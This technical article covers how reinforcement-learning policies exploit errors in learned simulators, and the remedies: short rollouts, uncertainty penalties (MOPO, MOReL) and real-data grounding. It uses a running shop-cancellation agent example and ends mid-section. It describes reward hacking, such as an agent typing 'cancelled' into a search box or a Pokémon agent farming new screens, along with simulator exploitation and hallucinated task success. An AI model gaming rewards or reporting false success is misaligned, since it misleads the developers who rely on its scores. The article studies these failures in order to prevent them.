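# Limiting how far a policy trusts a learned simulator: pessimism, uncertainty penalties and real data

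## How a policy comes to exploit a learned simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The trials can take place in the real environment, in a simulator that engineers have written by hand, or in a learned simulator. A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a model trained or prompted to predict what the environment does after each action. For example, a program that controls a robot arm can practice with a neural network that has learned from recordings how the arm moves, and a software agent can practice with a language model that writes the web page each click would bring up.

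Every learned simulator has errors. Simulator exploitation happens when a policy, the rule that chooses the agent's next action, scores well because of those errors. The agent looks competent in training and then fails in the real environment. The problem and most of the proposed solutions predate language models, so it is unclear how many of those solutions apply to them.

### An order to cancel

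Suppose an agent has to learn to cancel a customer's order on a shop's website. The shop does not want thousands of practice cancellations on its live system, so the developers use a language model to simulate the website.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions of the terms used here. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, which here includes the page on the screen and the order record behind it, which shows whether the parcel has left the warehouse. The agent sees only the page, and a simulator that works from the page alone has to make up the record. An *action* is a click or a piece of typed text. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. In the real shop, this is the shop's own software, which the language-model simulator approximates. The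 *reward* is 1 if the shop cancels the right order and 0 otherwise. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one real or simulated run of states and actions from the first page to the last. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for a little less, and the *value* of a policy is its average return.

The probability of a rollout is a product of alternating factors:

p(rollout) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

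Here d₀ is the probability of starting in state s₀, π is the policy, and T is the transition model. Training changes π, while moving from the real shop to the simulator replaces T with an approximation at every step of every rollout.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators of this kind, in which language models predict the next web page, terminal output or tool response. The most direct way to build one is to fine-tune a language model on recorded triples of state, action and next state, and one project collected 1.06 million real web trajectories to do so. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), a language model is given recorded online shopping sessions, each marked as a success or a failure, and prompted to explain briefly how the site should respond at each step. Those explanations help train the simulator. According to *Beyond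 State Consistency* (2026), a simulator of the WebShop test site has to produce plausible search results, keep product details the same from page to page, and correctly signal that a purchase has gone through.

Learned simulators are appealing mostly because they reduce the need for real interaction, which Levine and colleagues point out is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or health care. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* that a learned model can also run faster than the system it imitates, because it avoids steps such as solving physics equations and makes good use of deep-learning software. A learned simulator also gets more out of old records. In *online* training, the policy keeps acting in the real environment, and each new version gathers fresh experience. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from interactions recorded before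 training began. A simulator built from those records lets an offline learner try actions that nobody in them took, which is a major attraction but also the source of the errors.

### Why optimization finds the errors

A policy π has value J(π) in the real shop and Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π) in the simulator, where e(π) is the simulator's error about that policy. Training pushes Ĵ(π) up, which can happen because the policy gets better in the real shop or because the simulator overestimates it more. The training signal doesn't distinguish between the two.

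Suppose there are ten plans for cancelling the order, such as going through the order history, the help chat or the link in the confirmation email, and each really works 50 percent of the time. The simulator estimates each plan's success rate with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan with the highest estimate will have an estimated success rate of about 65 percent on average, even though it really works only 50 percent of the time.

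Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures. The average overestimate is zero with one plan, 0.56 standard deviations with two, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing with more plans, but ever more slowly. This can happen even when every estimate is unbiased, because the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best plan's, which is zero on average.

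The overestimate shrinks when plans differ widely in true value, because the best plan then tends to be the one chosen. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected overestimate for three plans of 0.85 when their true values are equal, 0.54 when they are spaced one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are spaced three apart. These figures replaced earlier ones that had understated the problem. Errors shared by all plans also matter less, because they don't change the ranking. For example, if the simulated login page always loads and the real one sometimes does not, every plan's estimated value rises by about the same amount.

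When ten plans are equally good, the only harm in choosing the one with the highest estimate is that the result tends to fall short of that estimate. When some plans are worse than others, noisy estimates can also lead the policy to choose a worse plan. Suppose one well-documented plan works 60 percent of the time, and the simulator estimates this accurately. Suppose also that ten obscure plans each work 45 percent of the time, and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each obscure plan then has a 16 percent chance of looking better than the good one, and the chance that at least one does is 82 percent. A policy in training chooses among far more than ten plans.

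All of this assumes random error, which is usually handled by splitting the data and training one model to choose the plan and another to evaluate it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this fails when the models have systematic errors, as learned models generally do. They built a synthetic version of a real problem, the assignment of refugees to cities, in which no assignment rule could beat a random one. Standard model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60 percent. Resampling the data did not remove these false gains, and neither high accuracy on held-out data nor separate models for choosing and evaluating rules them out. Refugee matching is a simpler setting than the shop, because it involves one decision per person and no long rollouts. But in the shop too, a second simulator trained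 on the other half of the same logs may well give the same bad plan a high score.

A policy comes to exploit a learned simulator because of *distribution shift*. The simulator learns from the states and actions in its data, and a new policy reaches different ones. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the policy may visit states about which the fixed dataset holds no information. Bastani and colleagues found in their theoretical work that a bias that is small on historical data can become large under a new policy's decisions. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate for a new policy. Li and colleagues report that language models can predict the next state with about 99 percent accuracy in structured text games, but that is an average over the test transitions, and training gives a policy an incentive to seek out the one percent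 that the model gets wrong.

### Two kinds of not knowing

Several of the remedies depend on a simulator that can flag its own unreliable predictions, so it matters why a prediction is uncertain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the usual division. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. If the shop's server times out on one click in fifty, more logs will give a better estimate of the rate but won't help predict which click will time out next. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data. If nobody in the logs ever tried to cancel an order after half of it had shipped, the simulator has to guess what happens, and more data could provide the answer.

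However, more data doesn't always help. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty survives any amount of further data from the same source but disappears after one observation from a different source. A million more logs of ordinary cancellations may not show how the shop handles half-shipped orders, while a single attempt in the real shop could. Simulator exploitation depends on epistemic uncertainty. Timeouts make a plan less reliable, but a simulator trained on enough of them will predict their rate correctly, which leaves the policy nothing to exploit.

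### The policy that put out the fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the best-known early demonstration. It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 rollouts of a player acting at random in Doom. They trained one neural network to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers, and another, called M, to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die in it. They then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters, entirely inside M's simulation of the game, and only afterwards had it play the real one.

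In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. No such trick exists in real Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the exploit partly to the controller's access to M's internal memory, which is like letting a player look inside the game engine. With that access, the controller could learn which movements pushed M into a harmless state.

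To counter this, they made the imagined game more random. M outputs a weighted mixture of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how freely the simulation samples from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 rollouts of the real game. The figures after ± show the spread.

| Temperature in training | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
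|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller plays almost perfectly in the imagined game but slightly worse than random in the real one. M is then almost deterministic and, whatever the controller does, never jumps to the branch of the mixture in which a monster fires, so the controller doesn't learn to dodge. Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back and makes their paths harder to predict, and tricks that rely on one precise response from M stop working reliably. Sometimes the imagined player dies for no visible reason. At 1.15, the imagined game is harder than the real one, and the controller does better in reality than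 in training. At 1.30, its average score in the real game drops, though the results are steadier.

The experiment shows the failure very clearly, but raising the temperature is a crude remedy. It adds noise everywhere, including where M is right, and takes no account of where M lacks data. The imagined scores can't be used to choose the temperature either, because they fall steadily as it rises. The best setting, 1.15, can be identified only from scores in the real game, so someone with logs but no access to the real environment could not have chosen it. Language models also have a temperature setting, but it is far from clear that raising it would make a simulated shop stricter about shipped parcels, and it might only make the pages stranger.

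### Wrong dynamics and wrong objectives

Simulator exploitation is easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, in which a policy satisfies the reward as written but doesn't do what the designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues distinguish the two in their collection of anecdotes. In one, an agent playing Pokémon Red was rewarded for seeing new screens, so it stayed near some animated water and flowers that kept producing them. The agent was playing the real game, and the fault was in the reward. In the fireball trick, survival was a good objective, but the simulator's imagined physics was wrong.

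In the shop, suppose the reward checks whether the word "cancelled" appears on the page. An agent that types "cancelled" into the search box is hacking the reward, and this works on the live site too. Now suppose the reward checks the order record correctly, but the simulator marks an order as cancelled after its parcel has left, a lenient transition that the real shop would refuse. An agent that relies on this is exploiting the simulator. Running the policy in the real shop under the same reward distinguishes the two cases, because a hacked reward stays high there, while a score that came from the simulator's errors falls sharply. The two are harder to tell apart when a language model both writes the page and judges whether the task is done, because either role can then produce a hallucinated success, a task reported as done that would not be done in reality.

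*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines simulator exploitation and reward hacking as reversals in how policies are ranked. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment, and a reward is hackable if the same reversal occurs between it and the true reward. The paper also proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, which suggests that the practical aim is to limit the damage.

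### The main remedies

One approach keeps imagined rollouts short, so that the policy has few steps in which to drift to states where the simulator is wrong. Another is pessimism, which values a plan below its predicted return where the data support it poorly. This is usually done by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the imagined reward. The penalty is commonly based on ensemble disagreement, the spread between the predictions of several models trained on the same data. Behavior regularization keeps the policy close to the actions in the logs or to a trusted reference policy. Some researchers train the policy across many plausible simulators without explicit pessimism, so that exploiting an error in only one of them yields little reward. Real-data grounding uses outcomes from the real environment during training, either to correct the policy directly or to retrain the simulator on the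 states the policy has begun to visit. For software, the agent can instead practice in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real program that developers can reset after every attempt, with no learned simulator.

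## Keeping imagined rollouts short

The simplest remedy is to leave the simulator unchanged and limit how long the policy stays in it. A learned simulator is usually most accurate when predicting one step ahead from a state that resembles its data. Every later step starts from a state the simulator produced, so an early mistake affects the input to every step after it. Some researchers therefore conclude that a policy should practice in the simulator for only a few steps at a time, starting each attempt from a real state.

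### How errors compound

Suppose each step in the simulated shop has an independent 2 percent chance of differing from what the real shop would do. The chance that a run still matches reality after t steps is then 0.98 to the power t, so the chance that it has diverged is about 10 percent after 5 steps, 33 percent after 20 and 64 percent after 50.

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result from 2002, turns an error per step into an error in a policy's value. Let δ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the simulator and the real environment give to any set of next states, whatever the current state and action. It is 0 when the two agree exactly and 1 when, for some state and action, they never produce the same next state. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator has the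 reward rule right, the original lemma gives

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, no policy's total reward can exceed 100, yet the original lemma allows an error of 198. The newer bound allows 66. The original is looser because it adds another 2 percent error at every step, even for runs that have already diverged from the real environment.

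Lobel and Parr also constructed a pair of environments whose values differ by exactly the amount in their bound. In one, the policy receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, each step carries a small chance of entering a state that has no reward and no exit. So the worst case requires errors from which a run never recovers. If the simulated shop shows the wrong advertisement, the run may recover at the next click, but if it cancels an order that has already shipped, every later page is based on a false record.

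In text simulators, the error rate also rises as a rollout gets longer. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports how often two kinds of language-model simulator failed checks on the simulated state. The failure rates were 3.2 and 3.9 percent over the first five steps, and 8.3 and 10.6 percent beyond step 25. The independent-error calculation would be too optimistic for the later steps.

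Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how such errors affect whole tasks. They had agents act inside a fine-tuned simulator, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the replay's success rate by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the simulator predicted 99.9 percent of single steps exactly and the ratio was 0.96. On the WebShop test site, it predicted 79 percent exactly and the ratio was 0.67. The agents were off-the-shelf language models that had not trained in the simulator, so these losses come from ordinary drift, not from a policy learning to seek out the simulator's errors.

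Another response to compounding errors is to stop feeding predictions back in. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the current state and a whole sequence of actions, and had it list the change each action would cause. Ordinary code then applied those changes. When the researchers planted a false fact in the state, step-by-step simulation carried it forward, while its effect faded under their method. On one science game, their simulator scored 12.3 percent higher at ten steps, in relative terms, than the best baseline working from the raw history. But the method needs all the actions in advance, so it suits an agent comparing finished plans better than one that reads each page before choosing its next click.

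### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* provides a more general argument for caution about long horizons. With J_T(π) for the value of policy π under transition model T, the reversed ranking by which the paper defines exploitation is

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The main theorem covers pairs of models that are *non-trivial* (neither gives every policy the same value) and *non-equivalent* (they don't rank all policies identically). Every such pair is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, a set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities.

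The proof compares the two models' gradients, the directions in which a policy's value increases fastest under each model. If the directions differ at some policy, some small change to that policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the original and changed policies form a reversed pair. If the directions coincide throughout an open set of policies, the algebraic form of the value function forces the two models to rank all policies alike, a case the theorem excludes. Restricting training to near-optimal policies doesn't rule out reversed pairs, because the set of near-optimal policies also contains an open set.

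A developer could instead restrict the agent to a fixed list of plans. The theorem doesn't cover finite lists, but that doesn't guarantee they are safe. Even with two plans, a simulator that ranks them in the wrong order is exploitable. For reward functions, an earlier result shows that, apart from degenerate cases, every finite list of policies has an imperfect reward that misses some differences between the policies but never reverses one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that this doesn't carry over to transition models. In the counterexample, three policies keep the same order under all possible transitions, so all the models are equivalent and none can misrank the policies. This doesn't show that finite lists are unsafe, and many may still be safe with a particular simulator.

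The theorem establishes that a reversal exists, but the reversal may be tiny. The paper therefore defines a weaker property, ε-exploitability, which requires each model to prefer its favored policy by more than ε. Combining this with Lobel and Parr's bound gives a *safe horizon*:

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

Here ε is the largest reversal the developer will tolerate, on a scale where 1 is the most a policy can earn in a single step, and δ is the worst-case transition error defined above. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter much. H is the longest effective horizon at which the bound rules out any reversal larger than ε.

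At ε = 0.2, H is about 5.1 for δ = 0.01 and 14.7 for δ = 0.001, so a tenfold cut in error lengthens the horizon less than threefold. H limits how far ahead the policy values rewards, so keeping rollouts to 5 steps doesn't by itself satisfy the limit. An effective horizon of 5.1 means a discount factor of about 0.8, so a cancellation 12 steps away counts for 7 percent of its full value.

Tasks with a single reward at the end allow longer rollouts. For such tasks, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the simulator's contribution to the value error by the number of steps times the error per step. With an error per step of δ = 0.01, the value error in an undiscounted 20-step task would stay within ε = 0.2 if the judge of the final state makes no mistakes.

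Neither calculation gives a usable number for a language-model simulator, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions. Suppose the real shop always refuses to cancel a shipped order and the simulator always allows it. Then δ is 1, even if the simulator predicts every other page perfectly, and H falls to 1.2 steps. Nobody can measure δ from the logs either, because the worst error may be in an action they don't contain.

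If every difference in a page's text counts as a different state, harmless paraphrases raise δ as much as false order records do. *From Word to World* shows that this effect can be large. In the game TextWorld, its simulator matched only 71 percent of next states exactly, yet the replay ratio was 0.92. The formula supports using a shorter horizon when the simulator is less accurate, but a developer still has to choose the length by experiment.

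### Branching from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, turned the principle into a training method called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. It works as follows:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the algorithm stores each real step. After every 1,000 steps, it retrains an ensemble of seven neural networks on the stored data. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward.
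2. After each real step, the algorithm draws 400 states at random from the stored data. From each one, the policy takes k steps in the simulator, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction.
3. The algorithm updates the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined steps, and the policy then takes its next real step.

Imagined rollouts that start from stored states don't have to be as long as the task. A robot's run may last 1,000 steps, but rollouts can start from real states recorded all along it, so none has to cover the whole run.

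Janner and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the policy's real value. With its terms collected, it reads

J(π) ≥ Ĵₖ(π) − 2R [γᵏc/(1 − γ)² + km/(1 − γ)]

Ĵₖ(π) is the value estimated with branched rollouts of length k, and R is the largest possible reward. c measures how far the policy has moved from the one that gathered the data, and m is the simulator's average error per step under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the term with c, because results depend less on where the old policy went, but they add simulator error. Going from k steps to k + 1 improves the bound only while γᵏc is greater than m, so even the first step helps only if c is greater than m.

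The stored data come from the old policy, so they don't directly give m, the simulator's error on states that the new policy visits. A worst-case estimate sets m to the error on the old data plus 2c. Since γᵏc cannot exceed 2c, the best rollout length is then zero, which means not using the simulator at all. To justify a positive k, Janner and colleagues measured how fast the simulator's error grew as the policy moved away from its data, and found that it grew more slowly when the simulator had more training data. The case for short rollouts therefore depends on measurements of how well a simulator generalizes, which may differ a good deal between simulating a robot's joints and simulating a shop's cancellation rules.

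On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a learned simulator did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping k at 1 retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, even though the simulator was still fairly accurate at that length. At 500 steps, it was too inaccurate for effective learning. Extra policy updates without imagined data helped only slightly, so some of the improvement came from the simulator.

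Janner and colleagues also checked directly for exploitation. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the simulator and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all the tasks simulated returns tended to be lower than real ones. This is good evidence that short rollouts can prevent exploitation, but the method also used an ensemble to make predictions and collected new real data throughout training. The new data let the simulator learn about states the policy had begun to visit. An agent that learns only from old logs can't correct its simulator this way.

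### When success comes at the end

Hopper gives a reward at every step for moving forward, so even a one-step rollout contains some information about whether an action was good. The agent cancelling an order, by contrast, earns nothing until the shop confirms the cancellation. If the task takes 12 steps and rollouts last k = 3 steps, a rollout that branches from the first page ends with a reward of zero whether or not the agent was making progress.

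MBPO copes with the missing future by training a *critic*, a network that estimates the total reward still to come from a given state. After a k-step rollout, the estimated value of the starting action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏQ

where the r's are imagined rewards and Q is the critic's estimate at the last state. When all the rewards are zero, only the critic's estimate remains. Rollouts that branch from pages near the end can still reach the confirmation, and repeated updates can pass that value back to earlier pages. This requires logs that contain such pages, and a critic that doesn't overestimate states it has rarely seen. Shorter rollouts therefore reduce the policy's exposure to one learned model's errors by making it rely more on another's.

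Language-model agents may be trained without a critic. The agents in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* were trained with GRPO, which scores several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If every attempt stops at step 3 with a score of zero, none beats the average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A developer who wants short rollouts then has to add a critic or some other way to score unfinished attempts.

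*Predict the Reward, Not the World* trains a model to predict the final result from the current state and a proposed action, without simulating the steps in between. This removes the error that grows with the number of simulated steps but introduces the predictor's own error. The change is an improvement only if the predictor is accurate for the actions a new policy will choose, because optimization can exploit errors in the predictor just as it exploits errors in a simulator.

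Branching a rollout from a logged state is also harder in software environments than in robotics. Resetting a robot simulator means copying in stored positions and velocities, but a logged web page may not show everything the simulator needs, such as whether a customer's parcel has left the warehouse. Starting the simulator from the full session history can supply some of this missing information, but not necessarily all of it.

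### Stopping when uncertainty rises

With a fixed k, rollouts are the same length even where the simulator is less reliable. In the shop, the simulator might predict ten steps of ordinary browsing well but fail on the first click involving a half-shipped order. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) introduces MACURA, an algorithm that varies the length. It measures ensemble disagreement at each step and ends the rollout once the disagreement passes a threshold. The threshold comes from the disagreement seen on the first step of the rollouts so far, multiplied by a factor that the developer tunes.

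MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the robot-control tasks and usually reached a higher final score. Part of the advantage came from adding randomness to the policy's actions in the real environment to help it explore. Without this, MACURA did much worse on a humanoid robot. Earlier attempts to shorten rollouts based on estimated uncertainty had achieved little, according to *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022). The paper also cites a 2018 finding that one-step rollouts offer little benefit in high-dimensional tasks, where they produce too little unfamiliar experience.

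Frauenknecht and colleagues found that the policy exploited the simulator when they set the threshold too high. Training also became unstable when the threshold was too low, probably because the surviving rollouts covered too narrow a range of states and the critic overfitted to them. They also capped rollouts at ten steps, since errors that each fall below the threshold can still add up.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) removed that limit. Their rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps, which reduced the critic's overestimates. Late rewards remained difficult, however. In AntMaze, where a robot earns a reward only for reaching its goal in a maze, their method averaged 28.8 points, against 64.9 for the best competing method with a learned simulator. Ni and colleagues attribute this partly to narrow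 data and physical contacts that are hard to model.

All of these stopping rules compare numerical predictions, such as the position of a leg. Two language-model simulators can produce differently worded pages that both show the order as cancelled, or nearly identical pages where only one shows it as cancelled. A stopping rule for the shop would have to measure disagreement about the order record.

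## Penalizing what the model does not know

A stopping rule cuts off a rollout once the simulator becomes unreliable. Another option is to let the rollout continue and charge the policy for each uncertain step, by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the imagined reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u(s,a) estimates how wrong the simulator may be about action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that uncertainty. The policy may still try something unfamiliar, but only when the simulator predicts a gain larger than the penalty.

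### Two plans for a half-shipped order

Suppose half of a customer's order has shipped, and the agent can cancel the rest in two ways. It can ask in the help chat, which many customers in the logs did and which works 60 percent of the time. The simulator predicts this rate correctly, so the plan has a value of 0.6 and u = 0. The agent can also press a cancel button that nobody in the logs pressed on such an order. The simulator predicts certain success, a value of 1.0, but with u = 0.5, meaning the real chance of success could be as low as 50 percent.

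With the penalty, the button is worth 1.0 − 0.5λ and the chat is still worth 0.6. The two are equal at λ = 0.8, so the agent presses the button below that value and uses the chat above it. At λ = 1, the button's penalized value is 0.5, which is the worst it could do in the real shop. If the button does always work, an agent that uses the chat instead gives up 40 percentage points.

Suppose the estimate of u for the button is half its proper size, 0.25 instead of 0.5. At λ = 1 the button appears to be worth at least 0.75, so the agent presses it, although the real success rate may be 50 percent. Avoiding this would require a λ above 1.6. Doubling λ works if every u is too small by the same factor. But suppose a third plan has an imagined value of 0.8 and a correctly estimated u of 0.15. At λ = 1 its penalized value is 0.65, and the agent rightly prefers it to the chat. At λ = 2 its penalized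 value is 0.5, and the agent rejects it. Changing λ can correct the overall scale of u, but not estimates that are too low for some plans and right for others.

### Why the penalized return is a lower bound

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave the best-known argument for this kind of penalty. Let V(s) be the value of the policy in the real environment from state s onward, and let

G(s,a) = E[V(s′) under the simulator] − E[V(s′) under the real environment]

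G is the amount by which one simulated step overstates the policy's real prospects.

Now imagine running the policy in the simulator for j steps and in the real environment after that. With j = 0 this gives the real value J(π), and as j grows it approaches the simulated value Ĵ(π). Each increase of j by one replaces a single real step with a simulated one, and so changes the value by the average G at that step, discounted. Adding up all the changes gives

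Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[Σ γᵗ G(sₜ,aₜ)]

where the average is over rollouts in the simulator. This is an exact equation, but nobody can compute G, because it depends on the real value function.

G can be bounded, though. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If the simulator's probabilities for any set of next states are wrong by at most u(s,a), then G is at most u(s,a)/(1 − γ). Setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) therefore gives

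J(π) ≥ E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) − λu(sₜ,aₜ))]

The right-hand side is the policy's return in the simulator after subtracting the penalty. If training raises it to 0.7, the policy's return in the real environment is at least 0.7.

The strongest case for pessimism is that the inequality holds for every policy at once, so searching through more policies can't break it. The optimizer's curse, by contrast, gets worse with every plan added. The earlier example with one good plan and ten obscure ones shows a milder, statistical form of this protection. Noisy estimates gave an 82 percent chance that some obscure plan would look better than the good one. Subtracting one standard deviation from each obscure plan's estimate cuts that chance to 21 percent, and subtracting two cuts it to about 1 percent. The bound also depends only on errors along the policy's own simulated path, whereas the safe horizon depended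 on the worst error anywhere, so one badly simulated page could make it very short.

The argument requires u to be at least as large as the simulator's true error for every state and action, including those missing from the logs. Yu and colleagues call such a u an *admissible error estimator* and assume that one is available. They also assume that the reward rule is known or that u covers errors in the predicted reward.

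Under these assumptions, and if training finds the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return, then for every other policy π

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π)

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's simulated rollouts. The factor of 2 appears because the simulator may undervalue π by up to λε(π), and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. For the policy that produced the logs, ε should be small, so π̂ should do about as well or better. It will come close to the best possible policy only if that policy stays mostly where the simulator is accurate.

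The λ in the proof can be very large. At γ = 0.99 it is 99, so a 1 percent error brings a penalty of 0.99, almost all the reward available in a step. If a task gives a single reward of 1 at the end, V never exceeds 1 and λ = γ is enough, which is why a λ of about 1 was right for the half-shipped order.

In small environments, counting can give a justified u. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) describes two methods, PEVI and VI-LCB, that penalize actions the logs rarely contain. In one version of VI-LCB, the penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the logs show an action in a state, so four times as many examples halve it. A shop's customers rarely see exactly the same page twice, so a developer would have to count something coarser, such as how often anyone pressed a given button on an order with a given status.

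### The MOPO algorithm

MOPO adds the penalty to the branched-rollout method of Janner and colleagues, but collects no new real data. It trains seven networks on the logs and predicts with the five that do best on held-out data. Each network predicts an average and a standard deviation for every number in the next state and reward. At each imagined step, the algorithm subtracts λ times the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble from the predicted reward. The policy and its critic learn from batches that are 95 percent imagined steps and 5 percent logged ones.

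MOPO's penalty uses each network's own estimate of the spread of its predictions. Researchers often describe it as ensemble disagreement, but disagreement measures how far apart the networks' average predictions are. The penalty can be large when all seven networks make the same average prediction, and small when their averages differ widely but each network estimates little spread. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes the penalty as disagreement in one passage, although it gives the correct formula in another.

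Yu and colleagues compared the two on four robot-control tasks. Two used ordinary logs. In the other two, the robot had to do something new. A two-legged runner had to jump as well as run, and a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns, with the spread across runs after ±.

| Penalty | Two-legged runner, ordinary task | Walker, ordinary task | Two-legged runner, jumping | Four-legged robot, 30 degrees |
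|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation (MOPO) | 6406 ± 35 | 1916 ± 611 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6449 ± 115 | 1924 ± 752 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| Simulator's true error | 6984 ± 148 | – | 3819 ± 136 | – |
| No penalty | 6409 ± 429 | 1421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |

The two penalties do equally well on the ordinary tasks, and for the runner, even removing the penalty changes the average score little. On the new tasks a penalty is essential, and MOPO's scores about 12 percent higher than the disagreement penalty. That difference is only suggestive, because each method had only six runs and the results varied widely. On the jumping task, a penalty based on the model's true error does not clearly beat MOPO's. The true error is available only because the "real" robot is itself a physics program.

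The learned standard deviation may do well here because these robots' physics is deterministic. Benechehab and colleagues point out that all the error in such an environment is epistemic, so any spread a network learns reflects its failure to fit the data. In a shop whose server sometimes times out, a network would also learn a large spread for the timeouts, and the penalty would discourage clicks whose outcomes the simulator models accurately. Ni and colleagues note that the variance of an ensemble also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and that researchers have interpreted these penalties as measuring aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty or both.

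The new tasks also show that a pessimistic method can outperform the runs in its logs. At 30 degrees MOPO beat the best logged run, which scored 2312, and on the jumping task it scored more than twice the best logged run. The methods that kept the policy near logged behavior did much worse at jumping. MOPO still needs some relevant data. It scored below the best logged run at 45 degrees (2571 against 3169) and at 60 degrees (841 against 1954), and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

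### MOReL and the hard stop

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, developed a stricter method at the same time. It does use disagreement, measured as the largest distance between any two networks' predictions:

disc(s,a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s,a) − fⱼ(s,a)‖

The algorithm computes this for every logged step and sets a threshold at the mean plus β standard deviations, where β is a number the developer tunes. If the value for a state and action is above the threshold, the pair counts as unknown, and the agent moves to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a negative reward at every step. In the practical version, the rollout instead ends with one large negative reward, set 30 to 200 points below the lowest reward in the logs.

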